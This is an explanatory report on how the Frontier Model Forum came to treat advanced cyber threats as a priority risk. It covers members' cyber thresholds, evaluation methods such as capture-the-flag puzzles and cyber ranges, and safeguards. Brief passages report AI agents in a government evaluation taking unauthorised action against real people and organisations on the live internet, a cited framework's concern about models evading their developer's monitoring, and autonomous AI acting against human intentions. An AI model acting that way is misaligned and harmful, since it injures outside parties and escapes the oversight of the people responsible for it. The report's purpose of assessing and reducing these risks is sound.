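# Advanced cyber threats as a priority risk of the Frontier Model Forum

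## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and when did it make cyber threats a priority?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that six AI developers fund and oversee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It publishes guidance on testing the most capable AI models and keeping them safe, convenes working groups of its members' experts, and gives the companies a way to tell each other about dangers they find. It says it focuses on large risks to public safety and security, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and "advanced cyber threats", its term for severe, large-scale cyberattacks that an AI model could enable or carry out.

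When the companies set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, they didn't say it was meant to address cyber threats or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, though the Forum's recent statements can give that impression. The founding announcement doesn't mention CBRN threats, and it mentions cyber threats as something AI might help to fight. The Forum had made cyber threats one of its areas of work by August 2024, and it seems to have begun pairing them with CBRN threats in about March 2025.

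### Members, money and board

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in a joint statement on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. All six were still members on 4 June 2026, when the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, named them to a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026). As of September 2026, the Forum's list of announcements didn't mention any company joining or leaving since. The Forum's home page showed only the four founders' names in November 2026, but it had shown the same four in May 2024, so the list looks out of date. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies also plan a separate self-regulatory body.

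To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose public-safety and societal risks, and have review processes that could delay or suspend a release. The Forum's *Membership* page also lists a commitment to at least three years of funding.

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and business leagues. Such organisations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not argue for specific measures. The Forum does answer US agencies' requests for comment, and did so five times between September 2024 and March 2026.

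The Forum is funded by its members. Its first tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*, covers July 2023 to June 2024 and shows $2,000,000 in membership dues out of $2,001,096 in revenue, and about $1.03 million in spending. Each voting member can appoint one director. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, was on the first board. The companies that fund the Forum therefore also govern it, which raises questions about its independence.

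The founders also planned for outside advice, promising to set up an advisory board within months. The Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023) repeats the promise. In September 2024, the Forum's *Our mission* page still mentioned a global advisory board with members from academia and civil society. The current version omits that board and mentions only the executive director and the operating board of members' representatives.

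### Mandates and vocabulary

The Forum gives itself three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information.

The Forum has changed its definition of "frontier." In July 2023 the founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that excludes every model already on the market. For membership purposes, the Forum now counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk abilities. A new model can therefore qualify even if it is far behind the current leader. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broad so that more companies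 could contribute.

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy for finding and managing the most severe risks of its models. Meserole, in *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, calls such frameworks a new instrument of risk management and credits the Forum with a key role in pioneering them. The push to publish them came partly from governments. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including every member of the Forum signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which required each company to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

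Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what other available tools would give. A model that recites a page from a standard textbook gives almost none, since the person could have looked it up. To measure uplift, researchers give the same task to one group with the model and another with only ordinary resources such as internet search, usually assigning people to the groups at random. The Frontier Model Forum described this design in a December 2024 brief on testing models' biological abilities.

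A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. AI agents that detect zero-days in critical software are dual-use because they can help defenders fix flaws or help attackers exploit them before a patch exists. Meserole argues that these agents benefit society when responsible defenders control them and pose serious risks when malicious actors do. Such agents exist, and by Meserole's account, researchers at UC Berkeley used leading models of the time to find 15 zero-days in open-source projects in 2025.

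### The founding text of July 2023

Cyber threats entered the Forum's documents on the protective side of that divide. The founders set four objectives: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with policymakers and others, and support for applications that could help with society's greatest challenges. "Combating cyber threats" appears under applications, next to climate change and the early detection of cancer. Cybersecurity comes up once more, when the founders promise to share information according to the field's habits of responsible disclosure. (Under that custom, someone who finds a flaw normally tells the maker privately before telling the world.)

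The founders described risks in general terms, writing of "a wide range of potential risks" and "trust and safety risks". Their research topics included adversarial robustness, interpretability, oversight and anomaly detection, which are ways of studying and controlling models and are not tied to any particular catastrophe. The words "chemical", "biological", "radiological" and "nuclear" (CBRN) do not appear in the text.

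The companies already had some concern about cyberattacks at the time. OpenAI, for example, had recruited cybersecurity experts among its outside testers for GPT-4. But the companies hadn't written the concern into the Forum's purpose, and some later statements make this less clear. In the June 2026 testimony, Meserole said that since its founding the Forum had worked with its members on large-scale risks, "including and especially risks from advanced cyber capabilities". He was speaking to a subcommittee on cybersecurity, which probably explains the "especially". The phrase describes the period since mid-2024 much better than the Forum's first year.

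The Forum has since dropped the founding objective that mentioned cyber threats. In October 2023 it still had a general version of that objective, about using AI to address society's biggest challenges. By September 2024 its mission page listed three aims, which did not include supporting useful applications.

### From public safety in general to cyber threats by name

The Frontier Model Forum's next announcement, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, came on 25 October 2023. In it, the companies and several philanthropic partners committed more than $10 million to independent research, mainly on tests for "potentially dangerous capabilities". The announcement mentions national security but does not specify which capabilities count as dangerous or name cyber threats or CBRN as priorities.

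The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a brief published the day before, comes closer to addressing cyber threats. It explains red teaming, the practice of probing a system as an adversary would, and collects examples from members. OpenAI describes the testing of GPT-4 by 41 outside researchers and professionals, whose fields included cybersecurity, chemistry, biorisk, nuclear risks, economics, law and education. The brief gives far more space to biology. Anthropic reports more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months, and worries that models without safeguards could speed up the misuse of biology within two to three years. The brief is arguably the first Forum publication to treat cybersecurity as something to test models for, but it records what individual members had done and sets no priorities for the Forum.

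The next two documents did not name any specific danger. In the year-end review of December 2023, Meserole wrote only that powerful new capabilities had "raised concerns about risks". When Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the Frontier Model Forum mentioned only shared work on how frontier AI might pose risks to public safety.

The change shows in a progress update that the Frontier Model Forum published on 29 August 2024. There the Forum announced three workstreams on specific domains, chosen "given their importance to public safety":

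- Frontier AI and Bio, on how models might amplify or introduce biological threats.
- Frontier AI and Cyber, on the consequences of models that understand and write code increasingly well. The Forum said these might help defenders, and might also amplify existing threats and introduce new ones.
- Frontier AI Security, on protecting the models and the systems around them.

The Frontier Model Forum's cyber workstream covers the harm a model could do to other people's computers. Threats to the model itself fall under the separate security workstream.

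This seems to be the first document in which the Forum treats cyber threats from AI models as part of its work. The Forum must have made the decision a little before the announcement, since a standing group of its members' cyber experts had already begun to meet. There was not yet a CBRN heading or a workstream for chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. In September 2024, the mission page still gave the focus as risks to "public safety and critical infrastructure", which could include cyberattacks but didn't mention them.

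The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page records a call for research proposals on cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents, which closed in January 2025.

*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published by the Frontier Model Forum on 28 March 2025, lists CBRN and advanced cyber threats together. All the Forum's members had signed an agreement to tell each other about certain threats, vulnerabilities and capabilities. The Forum said the agreement was meant to manage key risks to national security and public safety, "including" both of these. It traced the agreement to its July 2023 mandate to set up trusted ways of sharing information. The founders did ask for such mechanisms, but for AI safety and risks in general. The narrower scope came out of the year of talks among the members' experts and lawyers that preceded the agreement.

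The Forum pairs CBRN and advanced cyber threats most strongly on its current mission page, where it says it "focuses primarily on managing significant risks to public safety and security" and gives these two as examples. It adopted this wording sometime between September 2024 and September 2026. "Primarily" applies to significant risks in general, and the Forum again introduces the examples with "including", so the list is open. Its sharing agreement and its description of its work on capability assessments also cover models' ability to act autonomously, but the mission statement names only CBRN and cyber threats.

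### Cyber and biology on the publication list

A stated priority and actual output can come apart, and here they did for a while. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, as of September 2026, has 18 issue briefs, five longer technical reports and one research update. Those on biology or cyber threats are these:

| Date | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | | Brief on AI for cyber defence |
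| December 2024 | Brief on types of safety evaluation | |
| March 2025 | Brief on tiers for reporting evaluations | |
| May 2025 | Brief on biosafety thresholds | |
| July 2025 | Brief on types of safeguard against misuse | |
| February 2026 | | Technical report on managing advanced cyber risks |
| July 2026 | Brief on AI agents and biological tools | Brief on multilingual evaluations, shared with CBRN |

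That makes five briefs on biology, compared with one brief and one technical report on cyber, plus one brief that covers both cyber and CBRN. The count leaves out the briefs on foundational security practices, securing AI agents and adversarial distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities), because they are about protecting AI systems. Counting them as cyber publications would close the gap.

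By the end of July 2025, the Forum had published four briefs on biological risk, covering how to test for it, how to report the results, where to set limits and what safeguards exist. It had published one brief on cyber, about defence. Its first publication devoted to cyber threats as a danger from AI models came on 13 February 2026, nearly eighteen months after it announced the workstream. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) similarly gives biology its own section, while cyber shares one with AI security.

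A head start in biology is a likelier explanation than caution for why the Frontier Model Forum published four briefs on bioweapons before one on cyber threats. Anthropic had run its long biosecurity exercise before the Forum had a director, and the Forum's first brief already contained a method and findings on biology to build on, but nothing comparable on cyber. Caution may still be part of the reason. On its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, the Forum warns that publications on AI and cyber threats can themselves create security risks, and says that experts review all such material before release. However, a brief on bioweapons carries the same risk, arguably a worse one. The Forum also has a private channel among its members, so the public list understates what it does.

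By 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's focus had begun to shift toward cyber. The Forum has also produced a framework for rating how serious it is when someone gets around a model's cyber safeguards, which was not on the September list. It had published briefs on biology, but the February 2026 report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, was its first technical report on a single domain. The four earlier technical reports covered capability assessments, risk categories and thresholds, mitigations, and outside assessments, each across all domains.

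## What counts as an advanced cyber threat, and why was it chosen?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* explains why the Forum treats cyberattacks as an extreme risk. The Forum published it in June 2025, almost ten months after announcing a cyber workstream. The report surveys what the members' frameworks cover and why, and it largely explains a choice the members had already made in those frameworks.

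### Four features and three domains

The Frontier Model Forum says frontier AI frameworks are especially valuable for risks that share four features:

- **Heightened marginal risk.** The model adds to the danger, and isn't just another way of doing what a search engine already does.
- **Severity and scale.** Many people could suffer severe harm, or the economic damage could run to "tens of billions of dollars". The Forum notes that developers have no standard figure.
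- **Credibility.** There is a believable path from the model to extreme harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could be instantaneous, or impossible to undo, and would probably come without much warning.

The Forum sees consensus emerging on three risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyber threats, and "advanced autonomous behavior", which means AI systems acting against human intentions or improving themselves faster than anyone can govern. It says each member's framework covers at least two of the three.

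The Forum is concerned that a frontier model could make attackers better at finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) or carrying out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure and other systems. Such attacks could hit several critical systems at once. Developers typically test whether a model could enable novel attacks that get past current defences, or sharply reduce the expertise needed for a sophisticated attack.

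This definition covers people misusing a model. A model that hacked on its own initiative would seem to belong under autonomous behavior, but the two categories can overlap. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes among its cyber risks the danger that a model could get around OpenAI's own monitoring.

The Forum explains its choice of these domains by describing a process called threat modelling. Experts start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to what a model might contribute, or they start from something a model can do and work forward. But the Forum's June 2025 report doesn't assess cyber against each of the four features. It relies mostly on agreement among the Forum's members, who didn't reach their views independently. OpenAI lists the Forum among its sources of advice on which risks to track, and says Meta's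 framework helped shape its criteria. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also credits conversations held through the Forum. The members' agreement is still some evidence, but weaker than six separate judgments would be.

OpenAI's criteria are close to the Forum's four features, but they also require the risk to be measurable. If OpenAI can't build a test that closely tracks the danger, it studies the capability further but doesn't set thresholds for it. Cyber risk meets this requirement fairly well, since a tester can check whether a model broke into a test machine.

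### NotPetya and the four features

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests that developers study past catastrophes such as NotPetya when they imagine the worst a model could help to cause. In June 2017, attackers slipped this malware into an update of a Ukrainian accounting program. It copied itself from machine to machine, scrambled their data and reached companies around the world within hours. It looked like ransomware, but paying didn't bring the files back. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military.

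NotPetya meets the test of credibility because the attack happened. Wired reported in 2018 that a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, which is at or just under the bottom of the Forum's range for severity. That is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, at least ten times the damage from NotPetya.

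NotPetya alone is not evidence of marginal risk, because the attackers didn't need a frontier model to carry it out. The marginal risk depends on who could carry out such an attack next time. Under OpenAI's version of this feature, an outcome counts as new if it was previously out of reach at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost. A similar attack by a few amateurs would therefore count, but one by the military unit behind NotPetya would count only if a model made it much cheaper or larger.

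Cyber fits the last feature least well. NotPetya was fast enough, but much of the damage could be repaired, and the shipping company Maersk reinstalled its computers in about ten days. A released pathogen can't be recalled. Cyber still qualifies because the Frontier Model Forum requires harm that is instantaneous *or* potentially irreversible. Elsewhere in the same report, however, the Forum says frameworks typically focus on risks that are "severe and irreversible", and most cyberattacks would not meet that description. In describing the two domains, it also calls CBRN harm irreversible but mentions only "widespread disruption" for cyber.

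I therefore think the case for including cyber rests on speed and on the possibility of attacks worse than any on record. It's reasonable to prepare for such attacks, but relying on that possibility makes cyber a less natural fit than biological weapons.

### Compute, risk, capability or outcome

A developer that lists cyber threats among its risks still has to decide how dangerous a model must be before it acts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes four ways to set that threshold.

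A compute threshold is a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, so a threshold may miss small models that can do harm and give evaluators many large, harmless ones to check. The Forum thinks compute is at best a first filter.

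Risk thresholds are the most direct. A developer sets a maximum probability and size for a harm, much as aviation regulators limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Regulators can do this because they have long records of how aircraft fail. Nobody has such records for frontier AI, so any number would be largely guesswork.

To set a capability threshold, the developer names an ability, such as finding zero-days without help, that would pose unacceptable risk without safeguards. Most frameworks use capability thresholds because testers can check for an ability more easily than they can estimate a probability, and because abilities are a better indicator of danger than compute. But these thresholds ignore context. The same ability is less dangerous in a model that only a hospital's security team can use.

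With an outcome threshold, the developer first describes an intolerable result and the scenarios that could lead to it, then asks whether the model would uniquely enable one of them. This approach focuses on harm rather than dual-use skills, but it is hard to write scenarios that are both realistic and complete.

For cyber, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers use compute to decide which models to examine, then compare each of those with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have materially changed.

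According to the Frontier Model Forum, crossing a capability threshold triggers closer assessment and perhaps stronger safeguards. The developer then asks whether the model is acceptable with those safeguards in place, so crossing the threshold doesn't by itself stop a release.

### The two core cyber thresholds

By February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum saw its members' cyber thresholds as variations on two ideas. In the first, which it calls "non-expert uplift", a model significantly helps people with limited cybersecurity expertise to conduct sophisticated attacks, for example through specialised knowledge, troubleshooting or step-by-step instruction. In the second, the "autonomous cyberattack", an AI system carries out an end-to-end attack without human intervention. Such a system could run continuously against many targets at once, without the fatigue and limited attention of human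 attackers.

The Forum isn't consistent about how much autonomy it means. Later in the report, it describes the same threshold as automating or scaling up "portions or the entirety" of an attack. That is a much lower bar, because even a script that scans a network for open ports automates a portion of an attack.

The table condenses the members' thresholds as the Forum recorded them in January 2026. Microsoft's Low and Medium levels are left out.

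| Member | What the model can do | Attacker's skill | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give material help in finding new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Moderate, e.g. undergraduate-level knowledge | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not specified | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Not specified | Not specified |
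| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automate the end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network | Not specified | Protected to best practice, e.g. fully patched, with multi-factor login |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Automate the discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | Not specified | Popular, up-to-date software that follows best practice |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through long-form fraud and scams at scale | Not specified | Individuals and companies |
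| Microsoft, High | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Low to medium | Includes critical infrastructure |
| Microsoft, Critical | Give meaningful help in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enable novel and effective attack strategies | Low for the former; expert and well-resourced for the latter | Hardened, for the expert's attacks |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating either whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Not specified | Reasonably hardened, for whole operations |
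| OpenAI, Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits of every severity without human intervention, or plan and execute novel attacks from a high-level goal | Not specified | Hardened, including many critical systems |

The Forum classes Meta's thresholds as outcome-based and everyone else's as capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's entry doesn't really fit the capability label, because it specifies no particular ability and uses "expected harm", which combines the probability and size of harm, as a risk threshold does.

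### What has changed since January 2026

The wording of Anthropic's entry comes from its May 2025 policy, where it describes a capability under "ongoing assessment". It was never a formal threshold. Anthropic said in the policy that the exact threshold and the safeguards it would require were not yet clear, partly because defenders might benefit from the same abilities.

On 24 February 2026, eleven days after the Forum's report came out, Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy that the Forum had cited. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its 8 July version, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyber. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's SB 53 law, does cover cyber offence and sorts models into tiers.

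Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, keeps a critical capability level for cyber, the company's term for a capability threshold. It also introduces lower "tracked" levels, which bring in proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. CBRN and AI research and misalignment have tracked levels, but cyber does not, although the company says it may add more.

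OpenAI's entry, with its two levels of High and Critical, matches its April 2025 framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Its earlier models had reached only High, according to Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026). Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

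### Attackers, targets and fraud

The members agree less than the phrase "emerging consensus" suggests. The Forum says almost all the thresholds focus on uplift that closes a gap in expertise, but only Amazon and Microsoft specify how skilled the attacker is. Amazon's threshold assumes an attacker who already has the equivalent of an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, so a model that helped only complete beginners might not meet it. The same model would meet Microsoft's threshold if the help was meaningful and the attack was severe enough.

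Sorting attackers by skill may also be getting less useful. In June 2026 Anthropic reported, based on its analysis of malicious use, that attackers were turning to AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. The company said the old ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones no longer work as well because AI can chain many of those stages together.

The thresholds also differ in their targets. Breaking into a neglected server is much easier than breaking into a well-run bank, and a threshold with no stated target could refer to either. Meta's is the most concrete, naming patching and multi-factor login as examples of defenses the model would have to beat. OpenAI's "reasonably hardened" leaves a lot to judgment. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls OpenAI's High threshold vague and its Critical threshold extremely high. It also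 objects that models might greatly help human hackers before they automate anything, which a threshold about automation could miss.

The clearest disagreement is over fraud. Meta treats mass scams as an outcome on a par with the compromise of a corporate network. Microsoft mentions phishing and social engineering only at its Medium level, where it is referring to low-level attacks. Scams deceive people and needn't involve breaking into any computer, so they don't fit neatly within the Forum's definition of the cyber domain. They don't fit the four features neatly either. The total losses could be enormous, but they would build up over months from many separate thefts, which gives a developer time to notice and respond.

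### Gaps the Forum concedes

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the thresholds leave some questions unsettled. Members refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, but nobody has defined these words, so each developer uses its own judgment. Two companies could test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking its own rules. The Forum also says there is little agreement on what counts as "best practice" security in a target.

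The Forum says the frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use the models, even though these groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception. The Forum offers two possible reasons to worry less about these groups: they may gain less from the tools right away, and they may pay more attention to international norms. I don't find the second reason convincing, because the US and British governments blame such a group for NotPetya, the Forum's own example of a catastrophe.

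The Forum also doesn't say how to count many small uplifts. Suppose a model helps 10,000 novices cause $2 million of damage each. The total is $20 billion, enough to meet the Forum's marker of severity, though each attack is far below it. A developer that looks only for a single very large attack would miss this. OpenAI's High threshold comes closest to covering it, because OpenAI's stated worry at that level is that automation could increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

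### Compared with what?

Developers measure a model's uplift against a baseline, which they can choose. A fixed baseline is what people could do at a set date, for example with the tools of 2023, while a marginal baseline is what they can do with the tools available now, including other companies' models.

The marginal approach has a flaw that the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of bringing down a hospital's network, and developers accept any model that adds less than five percentage points to what is already possible. If five models come out one after another and each adds four points, all five pass, but the novice's chance rises to 21%. The second model would have failed against a fixed baseline. One careless developer can also raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

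A fixed baseline can hold back a cautious company while less cautious ones carry on. It also ignores changes in the world that have nothing to do with AI, which is especially a problem in cybersecurity, where defenders patch old flaws and new ones keep appearing.

In June 2025 Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared their models with currently available tools. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before counting safeguards. OpenAI mixed the two approaches. It measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools of 2021, but its High threshold for cyber refers only to undated "existing bottlenecks". OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer has released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change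 publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic has since come to rely more on marginal reasoning. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic has dropped that commitment, arguing that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It still promises to say when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both its board and the trust that helps govern the company must approve the risk report.

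When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model that has reached a cyber threshold, it also considers what other public models can do. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open question. One approach it mentions is for developers to keep their safety standards at least as strict as the current norm, and to share enough about their safeguards for others to do the same. That would discourage companies from undercutting each other on safety, but it wouldn't stop risk creep, because a company could match everyone else's safeguards while each new model made attacks a little easier.

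## How does the Forum propose to measure and reduce the risk?

In its February 2026 report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers first describe a plausible attack and identify which steps hold attackers back. Developers would then test whether a model removes those obstacles, and weigh several kinds of evidence before deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. The Forum also lists safeguards to reduce the risk, including training a model to refuse requests and giving trusted defenders early access. It doesn't say which safeguards a developer should combine or how well they need to work.

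### From a threat scenario to a test

A threat scenario specifies who the attacker is, which weaknesses and techniques they use, what stages the attack goes through and how much damage it does. For the stages, the Forum points developers to schemes that security professionals already use. One is the Cyber Kill Chain, which breaks an attack into a sequence of steps. Another is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' known tactics and techniques. Developers should also write down their assumptions, such as the skills, tools and resources the attacker starts with.

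Suppose a small criminal group wants to shut down a town's water supply. Its members can learn who runs the plant, and perhaps get into an office computer, but none of them knows how to get from there to the control systems. A model would add a lot of danger by getting the group past this bottleneck, but little by helping only with the earlier steps.

The Forum calls a test of such a step a bottleneck assessment. It suggests checking whether a model can do any of these five things significantly better than other available resources:

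- help to plan an attack, for example by collecting information about a target
- find a new zero-day, alone or with a person
- develop complex malware, alone or with a person
- gain further access inside a system, alone or with a person
- carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself

These tasks differ widely in difficulty. Microsoft's framework rates gathering public information about cyber threats as Low, while the last task is nearly the same as the "autonomous cyberattack" threshold. The Forum wants developers to consider all five tasks together and to revise their scenarios as they learn how attackers use AI in practice.

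### Five kinds of test

Developers often test a model at three points: before they add safeguards, to see the most it can do; afterwards, to see how much the safeguards help; and as close as possible to release, because late training can change its abilities.

Many tests use hacking puzzles (capture-the-flag exercises), in which an AI agent has to break into a small, isolated system and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". This makes the result easy to check. Developers usually give the agent hacking tools to bring out its full ability, but each does so differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The agent also has a definite goal, whereas a real attacker has to work out what is worth attacking, and it may have seen a published solution during training.

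Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, are more realistic because the agent has to link many steps across several machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one that imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The following month, the Institute reported that a newer version had finished in six of ten attempts and completed a second range that no model had solved before.

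But nobody defends these networks, and the agent isn't penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The Institute therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. That matters for the Forum's members because several of their thresholds specify a hardened or well-protected target. Cyber tests can also be dangerous. In July 2026, agents in one of the AI Security Institute's evaluations took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet.

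Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually graded automatically, that make models easy to compare. Some test knowledge, some give an agent practical tasks, and some check how a model responds to harmful requests. Scores can be misleadingly high if the answers leaked into the training data. A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning models score so highly that it can no longer measure improvement.

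Most public cyber benchmarks are in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that English-only tests may understate the risk, since attackers also work in other languages and some technical knowledge is mainly available in those languages. To measure uplift in another language, developers need more than translated questions. They need to know what a person could find by searching in that language, and they need graders who know both the language and cybersecurity. Automated graders are not a safe substitute, since their grades differed materially from those of human experts in several of the ten languages covered by a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

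Red teaming, in which cybersecurity professionals probe a model freely, can uncover dangerous abilities that nobody thought to include in a fixed test. The Forum doesn't list weaknesses for this method, but the results must depend on who the experts are and how much time they have, so exercises are hard to compare.

Of these methods, only controlled trials, which compare people working with and without the model, directly measure uplift. They require participants and time, and companies have published few of them. In an appendix, the Frontier Model Forum lists more than 40 public documents on cyber evaluations and marks only two as including an uplift study, both from Meta in 2024. The list isn't complete, and companies may run trials they don't publish, but the gap is still serious because "non-expert uplift" is one of the two core thresholds. A puzzle score shows what an agent can do by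 itself, and a novice might get much less or much more out of the same model.

The Forum advises developers to base their decisions on the cumulative evidence, since a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It admits that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough.

### What Cybench can still show

Cybench, one of nine benchmarks the Forum lists as cited by its members, went from very hard for AI models to fully solved in under two years. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 puzzles from four professional-level hacking competitions, covering skills such as cryptography and web security. It rates each puzzle's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the best models of the time solved only puzzles that had taken people 11 minutes or less.

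In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved all 35 puzzles it was given, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic did not run the other five of the 40 because of limits in its infrastructure. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) therefore slightly overstated the result in telling the House subcommittee that the model had completed every task.

Anthropic concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough about the most capable models. A perfect score shows that a model has at least the skills the puzzles require, but not how much more it can do, whether the next model is better, or whether either could compromise a defended network. A low score still suggests that a smaller or older model lacks those skills. Developers can therefore use Cybench to rule out weak models, but not to judge how close a leading one is to a threshold.

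Benchmark saturation has already confused comparisons between leading models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found the April version of Mythos Preview much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but scores on many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two were close to the maximum, which obscured the gap.

The UK AI Security Institute has reached the same ceiling with its own short tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of task that a model can complete reliably, with a cap on how much text the model can process per task. Without the cap, success rates are too high for the Institute to calculate an estimate. The cap keeps models comparable over time, but the resulting estimates understate what they can do.

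Developers have moved to harder tests. CyberGym, also on the Forum's list, has 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce known flaws in real open-source software. Mythos Preview scored 83% on it, up from 67% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. For later 2026 models, Anthropic also reported results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, ExploitGym and a test of exploiting Firefox flaws that have since been patched. These tests are closer to real attacks than competition puzzles are, but at the present pace they will probably saturate too.

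### Safeguards at three levels

The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards by whether they change the model, the system around it or the wider world. The table gives the main examples.

| Level | Examples | Limits the Forum notes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training it to refuse harmful requests or answer dual-use ones safely; removing dangerous knowledge | Training changes behaviour without removing the underlying ability; removing knowledge is still experimental |
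| Deployed system | Automatic screening of requests and answers; monitoring of accounts; releasing the model in stages | Screening adds cost and delay; monitoring may flag harmless research |
| Society | Sharing threat intelligence; building defensive tools; vetted access for defenders | Legal and commercial obstacles; the best tools may reach only well-resourced organisations |

Cyber requests are particularly hard to screen because so many are dual-use. A programmer trying to fix flaws in code could send the same request as an intruder trying to exploit them. The Forum says that effective screening often has to consider who is asking, what the target is and whether the task is one of the bottlenecks. A model may not have reliable information about the first two.

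For Mythos Preview, Anthropic divided worrying requests into three groups. The first covers requests it expects to be almost never innocent, such as developing a computer worm. The second covers requests that have some legitimate uses but could do significant harm, such as developing exploits. The third covers requests that are frequently benign, such as finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic planned to block the first group in models on general release, and the second in many or most cases, which would inevitably stop some defenders from doing legitimate work.

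The Forum wants developers to test their safeguards as well as their models. Tests should include requests the model should refuse, requests it should handle cautiously and requests it should answer in full. Otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything. Developers should test the safeguards separately and together, and keep testing after release, because attackers adapt. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum has more recently modelled its rating scale for safeguard failures on how security professionals score software flaws.

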